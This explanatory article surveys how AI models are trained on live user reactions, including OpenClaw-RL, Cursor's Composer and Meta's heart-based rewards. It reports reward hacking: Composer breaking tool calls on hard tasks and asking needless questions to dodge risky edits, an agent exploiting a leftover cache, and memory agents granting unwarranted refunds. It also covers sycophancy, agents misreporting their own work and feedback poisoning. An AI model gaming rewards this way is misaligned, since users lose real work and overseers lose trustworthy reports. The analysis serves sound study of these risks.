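Corrections come only from people who notice a problem and mention it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people read answers containing errors and could then write a follow-up request. They named the error in 72% of the cases where they later said they had noticed it, but in 1% of the cases where they had only suspected it. Overall, they named about a third of the errors. The corrections in a log of these conversations would therefore cover many obvious errors but few that left people unsure.

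Cai and colleagues' labels suggest that users often don't point out mistakes outside experiments too. After factual errors on LMSYS, about 19% of users pointed out the mistake, 34% ignored it and moved on, and 23% continued as if nothing were wrong. In Ojewale and colleagues' study, about nine of the 45 failed conversations had no follow-up.

Users who respond to an agent's errors often sound calm. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined what users wrote when coding agents had misreported their own work. About 40% of the messages expressed dissatisfaction and 51% were neutral in tone, so a classifier that detects anger would miss many of these conversations.

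RLHI narrows the group of users further. Jin and colleagues kept only English conversations, from users who had between three and 100 of them, and had a language model select people who gave meaningful feedback. The rewriting method learned from 1,268 users. The same amount of data from only ten users produced worse results, so the diversity helped, but the selection still favours people who explain what they want.

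Companies could try to learn from silent readers in other ways. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. These data raised the accuracy of a reward model from 55% to 64%. But tracking people's eyes through a webcam is very intrusive for a gain of nine percentage points, and people who stay silent may not want an app to study their reactions.

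### The risk of rewarding answers that fit a profile

A profile can save people from repeating themselves. Jin and colleagues found that about 60% of a sample of WildChat users preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners, so a single style would suit many of them badly. But people's needs also change with the task. Some wanted step-by-step reasoning in maths but quick conclusions in everyday advice, and a five-line summary can easily miss this difference.

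In their results, when the rewriting model also received the user's profile while answering, its win rate for personal fit rose from 54.6% to 62.5%, but its win rate for following instructions fell slightly, from 45.5% to 44.5%. The model trained with profile-based rewards showed a similar trade-off.

The greater danger is sycophancy. Suppose a user's profile says they like confident answers without caveats, and they ask whether two medicines are safe together. A reward model that scores answers partly by how well they fit the profile may score a confident "yes" above a correct warning. The test with simulated users might not reveal this, because the judge also receives a profile and picks the answer that user would like. Real people may also prefer the worse answer, as later studies of advice show.

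Cai and colleagues warn that their system might cater to users' biases and misconceptions to earn more reward. Their table of values offers some protection, because a factual error has a negative value even if the user praises the answer. But this works only if the classifier spots the error without help from the user, who is pleased with the answer. A company could also restrict profiles to style, such as length, format and level of detail, and have a separate model check accuracy without seeing the profile.

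## OpenClaw-RL, a personal agent that learns from each reply

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on people's own computers, where it can read and write their files. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the language model behind the assistant while people are using it, so someone who corrects the agent may get a better answer the next day. Meta's RLHI method learned from old chat logs, so the people who had complained never saw the improvement.

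### From a complaint to new weights

In an invented exchange, a user asks her agent how much the household spent on electricity in March and mentions that the figures are in the budget file. The agent answers "You spent about $120" without opening the file. She replies, "you should have checked the file first", which is Wang and colleagues' own example of a useful correction.

The agent runs on her computer, but the model runs on a server. Every request to the model carries a session identifier, so the server can keep her conversation apart from other people's. The system separates *main-line turns*, in which the agent answers the user or uses a tool, from *side turns*, such as requests to organise the agent's memory. The model responds to both, but the system trains it only on main-line turns. Without this split, the system could match her complaint to a background request that came between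 the answer and her reply.

Her complaint reaches the server with the next main-line request. The server pairs it with the previous main-line turn in the session and passes both to a separate judge model, which scores the agent's answer:

- **+1** if the reply suggests success, for example because the user says thanks or moves on.
- **0** if the reply is ambiguous.
- **−1** if the user corrects the answer, asks for a change or repeats the request.

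The judge can vote several times, and the majority decides. Here the score is −1.

The judge also decides whether the reply contains anything that would have improved the answer. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Open the budget file before giving a figure." The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how probable each word of the old answer becomes. The model with the hint acts as a teacher for the same model without it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does something similar, using the user's own follow-up instead of a hint. A written hint can leave out irrelevant parts of the reply, but writing it gives the judge another chance to misread the user.

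Wang and colleagues call the score an *evaluative signal* and the hint a *directive signal*. Judging and training run separately from the model that answers users, who therefore don't have to wait for them. In the personal-agent tests, training started whenever the system had collected 16 examples, and the server switched to the new weights afterward.

### How the score and the hint change the model

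The training loss adds two parts for each word of the answer (strictly, each *token*, which may be only part of a word):

loss = score loss + hint loss

Both parts have the same form:

max(−A × ρ, −A × clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28))

Here ρ is the word's probability under the current weights, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training raises the word's probability if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative. The function "clip" keeps a number between two limits, so raising the probability by more than 28% or lowering it by more than 20% does not reduce the loss further.

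In the score loss, A is the judge's score. Methods of this type normally compare several answers to the same request, but a live user sees only one. All the words in "You spent about $120" therefore get an A of −1, including the harmless ones.

The hint loss is more selective. It covers the four words that the model considered most likely at each position and gives each its own A:

A = w × clip(log(probability with hint) − log(probability without hint), −1, 1)

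The weight w is the word's probability without the hint, rescaled so that the four weights add up to 1. With invented probabilities for the first word of the answer:

| First word | Without hint | With hint | Difference in logs | After clipping | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 | −1 | −0.60 |
| "Let" | 0.20 | 0.70 | +1.25 | +1 | +0.20 |
| "About" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
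| "In" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training makes "You" less likely and "Let" more likely, as in "Let me open the file." Without the clip, the A for "You" would be −1.08. Wang and colleagues found that the differences could be extreme, which makes training unstable. When they tested a tool-using model without the clip, its answers kept getting longer until half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth when the clip was used.

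The judge writes three hints. For each one, the system counts how many of the model's four likeliest words at each position are still among the four likeliest once the model has the hint. It picks the hint with the highest total over the whole answer, which keeps the teacher close enough to the model for small steps to be useful. Picking hints at random made learning slightly slower than using no hints (16.1 sessions against 15.8, with a larger model). But the rule also favours hints that change little. An empty hint would get a perfect total, so the method relies on the judge to reject useless hints beforehand.

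Scores are frequent because almost any reply can be scored. "Thanks, looks good" earns a +1 but contains nothing to turn into a hint. Each score carries little information, though, because it is only one of three values for an entire answer. Hints are available only when the user has explained what was wrong, but they yield four numbers for every word. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) provides separate evidence that models learn more from detailed feedback. A problem-solving model trained on step-by-step criticism from another model did 16.11 percentage points better than one trained on right-or-wrong rewards. The criticism mainly changed the words where the reasoning had failed.

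### Ten sessions with simulated users

No real people took part in the tests of the personal agent. Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users who worked with school maths problems. Each wanted something that was easy to check:

- A student doing homework wanted answers without signs of AI writing, such as bold text and numbered lists.
- A teaching assistant grading the homework wanted comments of at least 100 tokens.
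- A teacher wanted friendly comments, with phrases such as "well done!"

Every session began with a fixed message that didn't mention the preference. If the agent's answer didn't satisfy the preference, the simulated user asked for a revision. The researchers counted how many sessions it took until the agent's first answer satisfied the preference in three sessions in a row. They compared OpenClaw-RL with Mem0 and Cognee, which store notes about users and leave the model unchanged. The figures are averages over five runs and all three users.

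| Method | Sessions, three users training together | Sessions, each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints clearly worked better than using either alone. Using hints alone was by far the slowest, even though each hint contains more information than a score.

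The advantage over memory methods is less convincing. The 10.3-session figure is from the test in which all three users shared one model. When each user had a separate model, as one might expect of a personal agent, OpenClaw-RL only tied with the memory methods, and for the student it was slower than Mem0 (19.2 sessions against 13.4). Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helped because the three goals are related. Sharing may also have helped because three users together give the model more training for each session a user completes. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

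A trained agent doesn't need to read stored notes before every answer, but training needs much more equipment. The tests used eight graphics processors to serve, judge and train a model with only four billion parameters.

The simulated users were much easier to learn from than people would be. Each had one fixed preference and was instructed to ask for a revision whenever an answer fell short. In the WildChat and LMSYS logs, many people instead ignored errors or moved on to something new. The student's role is also unclear. In the paper's main text, the student wants to hide the use of AI, but under the published instructions, the simulated student must ask for explanations and never ask the agent to conceal its help.

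Matching a user's preference isn't always an improvement. After training, a comment that had read "Correct answer: 189 hours" became several paragraphs of praise with emojis, including "Brilliant work!" The test in the teacher's case checked for warm phrases, so undeserved praise would also have passed. And if a student wants to hide their use of AI, an agent that learns to help serves the student at the teacher's expense.

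### Crediting the whole stretch of work

OpenClaw-RL can penalize the wrong step. Suppose a user asks the agent to add her March bill to the budget file. The agent saves a new entry, the computer confirms the save, and the agent reports that it is done. She replies that the bill was already there and that the agent should have checked. The judge's instructions treat a tool result without errors as a success, so saving the duplicate earns +1. The judge then gives the final report −1 because it was the agent's latest turn before the complaint.

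*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), which applies the score from a user's reaction to every action the agent took between two user messages. Saving the duplicate and reporting it would both get the −1. FACA also uses a verified outcome, which is 1 if the database or device ends up in the right state and 0 otherwise.

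The researchers trained customer-service agents with a simulated customer, so they could run each task eight times and compare the attempts. A reaction counts as +1 if the customer agrees, finishes satisfied or provides information the agent asked for. It counts as −1 if the customer asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes the goal, and as 0 if the reply is vague. The value for each stretch of work is

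A = (outcome − average outcome) ÷ s₁ + 0.5 × (reaction − average reaction) ÷ s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the outcomes and reactions. The reactions come from the same point in the eight attempts, such as the customer's second reply.

Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed. The outcome part is +1 for successes and −1 for failures. If six customers reacted well at some point and two badly, the average reaction is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. A bad reaction contributes 0.5 × (−1.5 ÷ 0.87) = −0.87. In an attempt that eventually succeeded, that stretch still gets 1 − 0.87 = +0.13, so a customer's objection to a correct refusal doesn't have to outweigh a good result.

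Reactions are most useful when all eight attempts succeed or all fail, because the outcome part is then zero. This happened in 39% of groups when training an 8-billion-parameter model and in 31% with a 14-billion-parameter model.

Compared with training on outcomes alone, FACA raised average success on nine sets of customer-service tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one. These are averages over three training runs. Most of the gain came from the two telecom sets, where the larger model's success rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. On the other seven sets, the larger model's average rose by only about 0.4 percentage points, and the smaller model's by 2.7.

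Zhao and colleagues suggest a good reason for the difference. In the telecom tasks, customers change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their replies contain evidence about whether the agent's advice worked. A customer who asks an airline's agent to change a booking can't see whether the agent has updated the database correctly.

They also tested whether the timing and content of the reactions mattered, using one training run of the smaller model for each condition:

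| Reactions used in training | Average success, all nine sets | Average success, telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the preceding work | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| None, outcomes only | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Moved by one stretch of work | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Random | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Good and bad reversed | 15.1% | 17.1% |

Crediting reactions to the wrong stretch of work gave no benefit, which supports the method's central assumption. But the labels came from private notes that the simulated customer wrote with each message, for example that it was challenging a proposal. Real customers don't provide such notes, so a live system would need something like OpenClaw-RL's judge to interpret their messages.

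The labels can also encourage an agent to ask for information it doesn't need, because a reply that provides the information counts as +1 either way. Giving requested information was the most common reaction, at 36%, in a training run that the researchers recorded in detail. Zhao and colleagues limited the weight on reactions to 0.5 to reduce this kind of reward hacking. The verified outcome also helps for tasks such as booking a flight, but many personal tasks, such as giving advice about a family argument, have no outcome that a program can check.

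### Updating a profile instead of the weights

Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, use replies to change a user's profile and leave the language model alone. A small model turns what people say into notes, each with a condition and an action, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". General preferences go into every request. For the rest, the system ranks the notes and gives the model the best three:

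rank of a note = relevance to the request + match with the user's profile

The profile is a list of numbers that describes which kinds of notes have worked for this person. One part lasts across sessions, and another resets to zero each session. The match is high when the note and the profile point in similar directions.

The system uses keywords in the next message to calculate a reward between −1 and 1. "Incorrect" and "redo" lower the reward, and "thanks" and "continue" raise it. This takes little compute, but a keyword list could easily miss a criticism like "You should have checked the file first", which contains none of those words.

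A bad reaction doesn't necessarily mean that the system chose the wrong notes. The model may have had the right note and ignored it, or made an arithmetic mistake. The size of each update therefore depends on

g × (reward − the user's average reward)

where g is a guess at how far the choice of notes was responsible:

| Reaction | Relevant note retrieved? | g |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | No | 0.9 |
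| Very negative | Yes | 0.2 |
| Positive | Yes | 0.6 |
| Positive | No | 0.3 |

Suppose a user's average reward is 0.2 and a complaint gives −1, which is 1.2 below average. If the system found no relevant note, g is 0.9, so the result is 0.9 × −1.2 = −1.08 and the profile moves well away from the notes it used. If the system did find a relevant note, the model was probably at fault, so g is only 0.2 and the result is 0.2 × −1.2 = −0.24. When Hao and colleagues replayed their logs with g fixed at 1, the long-term profiles became more than five times as large and pointed in quite different directions.

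The designers guessed these values of g from how similar the notes were to the request. Measuring whether a note caused a reaction would require randomly withholding the note some of the time, as the Oralytics trial did with its prompts.

The researchers tested the system with 60 simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions of maths and coding tasks.

| Method | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | User's tokens per session |
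|---|---|---|---|
| Notes ranked with the profile | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Notes ranked without the profile | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| Written summary of each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |

The profile made a clear difference to the system's own notes, which otherwise seemed to overload the model. Compared with simple written summaries, it didn't significantly increase the number of tasks solved, but users typed about 7% less and slightly fewer sessions ran out of turns. The profiles captured preferences only weakly, with a correlation of just 0.04 between how similar two users' profiles were and how much their preferences overlapped.

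Reward hacking can happen even when an agent's weights don't change. An agent may store highly rated episodes and later copy them where they don't fit, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls *memory misevolution*. For example, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that during 100 simulated rounds of customer service, an agent granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. The paper also describes a service agent that offers refunds nobody has requested, and a medical agent that suggests deep breathing to someone who has been shot.

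Developers can also combine the two approaches. *MetaClaw* (2026) turns failures into short notes that the agent can use immediately, and updates the weights later, when the user isn't busy.

### When the judge gets it wrong

OpenClaw-RL's judge receives only the agent's output and what came next, not the user's original request, so it can't check whether a complaint is fair. It is also instructed to treat every change request as negative feedback. If a user gets exactly the long report they asked for and then writes "now make it shorter", the report gets −1. A reply with a factual error gets +1 if the user moves on without noticing it.

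Voting reduces random mistakes. If each vote has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. But voting doesn't help if the instructions lead the judge to misread the same reply every time. In most of Wang and colleagues' tests on other computer tasks, the judge voted only once. Replacing the judge with a larger model hardly changed the results for the simulated users (12.3 sessions against 12.5), but long comments and warm phrases are easy to recognise.

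### Other people's replies, hostile users and privacy

A shared model can pass one person's preferences on to everyone else. Sharing a model worked well for the student, the teaching assistant and the teacher because their opening messages described different tasks, and the model could learn a separate style for each. Wang and colleagues didn't test two users who make the same request but want opposite things. In that case, whoever replies more often might determine the style for both.

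Hostile users could do more harm. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with small models that a single ordinary user's ratings could make a shared model give everyone false information or insecure code, with little effect on its general test scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading corrections could poison their model and call for stronger filtering. False corrections might also come from a web page or email that the agent opens, because the judge writes hints from tool results too.

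Having many users offers some protection against poisoning. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves, for a different training method, that the number of preferences an attacker has to control grows with the square root of the amount of data. With 100 times as much data, an attacker needs about ten times as many preferences, which make up a share of the data one tenth as large. A personal agent has few users and little data, and it updates after every 16 examples, so one person could easily supply an entire batch.

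Both approaches raise privacy problems, but private information is easier to delete from memory than from a model's weights. Hao and colleagues say that stored notes and profiles need the same access controls and deletion rules as the conversations they come from. If a user wants the agent to forget about an illness, the operator can find the note and delete it. Training spreads the same information across the weights, leaving no single entry to delete, so the operator may have to go back to an older version or retrain. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on personal use may contain private information and attract attackers. If several people share the model, it could also reveal one user's details to another.

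## Cursor's coding agent, retrained on user reactions

OpenClaw-RL's developers tested their agent with simulated users, while Cursor, whose app helps people write software, has trained a commercial coding agent on the reactions of real customers. The agent runs on a model called Composer, and it edits files and runs commands when a programmer asks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the clearest public account of a company training an agent this way. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the app Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

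Companies mostly train coding models on simulated tasks. Jackson and colleagues argue that a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano adds that models can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behave differently in it. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

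### An earlier model that learned when to stay silent

Cursor first used live reactions to train Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

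expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if p is above 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790. The benefit would then come almost entirely from the drop in unwanted suggestions, from 700 to 487.

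### The five-hour cycle

Composer's training repeats four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version of the model and turns users' reactions into rewards.
2. Training uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its own tests to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse. One of them is CursorBench, whose tasks come from the company's own engineers, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).
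4. If the results are good, the new version goes to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

One cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day.

Jackson and colleagues report two user reactions that count toward the reward, whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, but they don't give the full formula. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor measures similar things when it tests changes to the software around its models. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's changes still in the user's code after a fixed time. A language model also reads the user's replies for signs of success, such as moving on to the next feature, or of failure, such as pasting in an error message.

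Programmers complain often enough to provide plenty of data. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code, from programmers who had chosen to share their logs. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

The cycle is short because the training method needs *on-policy data*, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. The method estimates how to change the weights from

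average of (reward × the change in weights that makes the chosen action more likely)

The average has to cover the actions the current model would take, in the proportions it would take them. Suppose an old version filled half of its edits with long comments, which users deleted, and the latest version rarely does so. Training on the old version's data would keep pushing the model away from comments and might remove useful ones too. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data raises the risk of this kind of overshooting.

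Large batches are necessary because individual reactions are noisy. A user may delete good code because their plans have changed, or keep bad code because they haven't run it yet. Averaging reduces these random errors, but halving them takes four times as many examples.

### What the A/B test showed

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Agent edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the agent's response time fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and 20% of answers had drawn dissatisfied follow-ups before, 19.4% would now, or six fewer per 1,000. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 65,000 answers from each version. Cursor has enough traffic for this, but Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error.

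The test used real customers, so it is stronger evidence than OpenClaw-RL's results. But it measured much the same reactions that Cursor uses for training, so we can't tell from it whether the software got better in ways users hadn't noticed. People may also have complained less because the answers came faster. And the share of edits that survive can rise if an agent avoids difficult edits, which Composer had at one point learned to do.

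### Why a broken tool call beat an honest attempt

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing *tool calls*, which are instructions in a format that the software can execute. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

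An invented example shows why this paid. Composer gets 700 easy tasks, on which it succeeds 90% of the time, and 300 hard ones, on which it succeeds 20% of the time. A success earns +1 and a failure −1. An honest attempt at a hard task has an expected reward of

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A broken call ends the task, and the software throws the example away.

| | Tries every task | Breaks the call on hard tasks |
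|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 690 | 630 |
| Average reward if Cursor discards broken calls | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Average reward if broken calls earn −1 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Discarding the broken calls more than doubles the average reward, although the agent completes 60 fewer tasks. Cursor's fix was to count broken calls as failures, so that an honest attempt earns more on average than a broken call, however hard the task is. Even with a 1% chance of success, an attempt has an expected reward of −0.98, compared with −1 for a broken call.

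A model can learn to make broken calls even though training never uses examples of them. The real attempts stay in the data, and on hard tasks they mostly get a reward of −1, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so the broken calls become more likely. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but this process doesn't require the model to have a plan.

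Some RL methods make the problem worse by comparing each reward with the average of the examples they keep. With an average of 0.38, an attempt's expected reward is above average only if its chance of success is above 69%. Once the hard tasks disappear from the data and the average rises to 0.80, that chance has to be above 90%. The agent could then start avoiding medium-difficulty tasks too.

### Questions that put off risky edits

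In the second hack, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix because clarifying questions are often useful. Jackson and colleagues say the incentive to ask never reversed, and that without a correction the agent would have made far fewer edits. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

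In another invented example, a good edit earns +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. The agent has a 40% chance of getting an edit right, so editing now has an expected reward of −0.2. If the request is vague, an answer from the user might raise the chance to 80% and the expected reward to +0.6, so the agent should ask. If the request is clear but the work is difficult, an answer doesn't help. The chance is still 40% and another question still scores better than an edit, so the agent can keep asking until the user gives up.

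Cursor could not solve this by treating every question as a failure, as it did with broken calls, because the agent would then guess at vague requests. One possible remedy is to give each question the reward for whatever happens next, with −1 if the user leaves without an edit. For the vague request, asking is then worth +0.6 if everyone answers. For the difficult one, if one user in ten gives up when asked, asking is worth

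0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.28

This is worse than the −0.2 for editing straight away. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they changed their own reward. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes separate tests for ambiguous requests and for questions the agent should answer without editing code. Such tests could show whether a correction has gone too far.

### What a missing reaction is worth

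Any rule for handling missing reactions becomes part of the reward, even if the designers think of it as data cleaning. Tab also earns 0 when it does nothing, which is sensible because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion and can keep typing. Composer's users had asked for work, so the same zero rewarded the agent for avoiding that work.

The opposite rule also causes errors. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training that records a rejection if the user doesn't accept a suggestion within 10 seconds. If someone spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it, the system still records a rejection. A model trained this way may learn to prefer short suggestions that people can check quickly.

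Simulated training has the same problem. Some developers leave out attempts that exceed the maximum length. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites one study in which this made outputs grow too quickly, as one would expect if exceeding the limit carries no penalty. Cursor tried leaving out overlong attempts at small scale, saw no benefit and kept them in the data.

An abandoned project can also look like a success, because nobody deletes the agent's code or complains about it. A basic safeguard is to track how many examples the software discards, and on which tasks. If the discards are due to chance, their share should stay about the same as the model trains. A rise on hard tasks suggests that the model is learning to avoid being measured.

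### Are real users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues say that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a benchmark just gets a higher score, whereas users want working software and will object if they don't get it. Cursor can therefore treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve the training.

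Cursor's later work supports part of this, namely that real work removes some of the loopholes that artificial tasks create. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which Cursor had deleted a feature from a program and the model had to write it again. In one case, the model found traces of the deleted code in a leftover cache and used them to recover part of the answer. No user was there to object, and Cursor found the problem with monitoring tools. In real work, this might not have been a problem, since a user who had lost code would probably be glad to have it recovered.

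But users' reactions alone did not stop either of Composer's two hacks. Any annoyance at broken calls could not lower the reward, because the software had discarded those examples. With the clarifying questions, Cursor's staff had to notice that the agent was editing less. Both hacks raised Composer's reward because it didn't capture what users want. Jackson and colleagues also say that raising a reward that truly captures what users want must produce a better model, which is true by definition.

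The bug-report argument holds best for failures that people notice quickly, such as an agent that stops editing or code that crashes when they run it. Even then, someone has to examine the pattern and find the fault in the reward. The argument is much weaker for hidden faults. An agent could avoid complaints about error messages by writing code that suppresses them. The program would then fail silently, and the user might move on to the next feature, which counts as a good sign.

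Security flaws are one example. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65.0% of the agent's output in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, and 55.9% in sessions where users wrote more of it themselves. Yet the almost entirely agent-written code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code written by people alone. Baumann and colleagues caution that users may keep more of this code because they check it less. If so, rewarding the agent when its code survives edits would favour code that nobody has read closely.

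Waiting longer before measuring survival helps only a little. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined code after programmers merged it into their projects. Within 14 days, programmers modified 9.6% of human-written lines, 8.3% of lines from agents working under human supervision, and 12.0% of lines from the more autonomous agent Devin. Most code survived for two weeks whoever wrote it, so survival is weak evidence of quality.

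Some damage also builds up across a project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller et al., 2025) compared 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. These projects used older models, so the figures don't measure Composer's quality, but they show that problems from an edit can appear long after the user has reacted to it.

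### Longer tasks and later models

In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to take on longer tasks in the background and users to return only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because people would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

A finished result is easier to judge in one respect, since the user can check whether the new feature works. But the user's reaction then covers hundreds of actions and doesn't show which of them mattered. Long tasks can also outlast the five-hour cycle. If a task takes eight hours, Cursor may have replaced the model before the user responds, so the data is no longer on-policy. People who delegate more may also check less. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code rose from under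 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

With Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed the problem of finding a mistake within a long task. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a written hint where the mistake happened, such as a reminder of the available tools, and uses the model with the hint as a teacher for that turn only. OpenClaw-RL uses hints in a similar way but draws them from users' replies and tool results. Cursor doesn't say in its announcement that its hints come from users.

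Cursor's newer models focus more on long tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, mainly on problems that take many hours, and says the model checks its own work better than its predecessor did. The announcement doesn't mention rewards from live users. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* reports that Cursor has also launched Projects, in which a coordinating agent can keep a piece of work going for months and delegate parts of it to thousands of other agents. If a user says after three months that the result is wrong, Cursor would have to work out which agent made the mistake, and when, before it could train on the complaint.

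## Reaction buttons at Meta and in ChatGPT

Cursor infers what programmers think of its agent from what they do next. Chatbot companies can also use explicit feedback, because many chat apps let people react to an answer with a heart or a thumb. In May 2025, researchers at Meta described an experiment in which they trained a chatbot to earn more hearts. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT because it flattered people. OpenAI had trained that version partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

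### Predicting hearts

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on an answer and pick a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as a reward partly because people who give them tend to come back. New users whose rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The comparison allowed for how much people had used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that pleasing answers bring people back, because someone who is fond of chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

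Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers collected a million answers, chosen so that 10% had hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate

P[Love] = probability that the user gives this answer a heart

from the answer, the latest request and up to ten earlier turns. An answer without a heart counted as 0, even if the user had liked it and simply moved on. On new data, if we take one answer with a heart and one without, the reward model gives the first a higher score 85% of the time.

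The hearts came from separate conversations, so there were no preference pairs. Han and colleagues checked how much this mattered by splitting up the pairs in a public dataset and training on the single answers. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell by only about 3%.

They also tested whether the scores predicted how live users would react. Ten versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and they compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta tried that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. Meta could therefore use the score as a *release gate*, a test that a new version must pass before it reaches the public. Han and colleagues recommend combining it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the score mainly reflects a positive tone. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

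### What changed as hearts counted for more

The researchers then trained a language model with three rewards. One predicted which answers trained annotators would find helpful, one penalized unsafe answers, and the third was P[Love]. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the objective was roughly

0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × P[Love]

where w was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights set how strongly each task shaped the model. The model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Meta then compared the three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

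| | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with w = 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37%, while the interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 19%. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, although one person may send many. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

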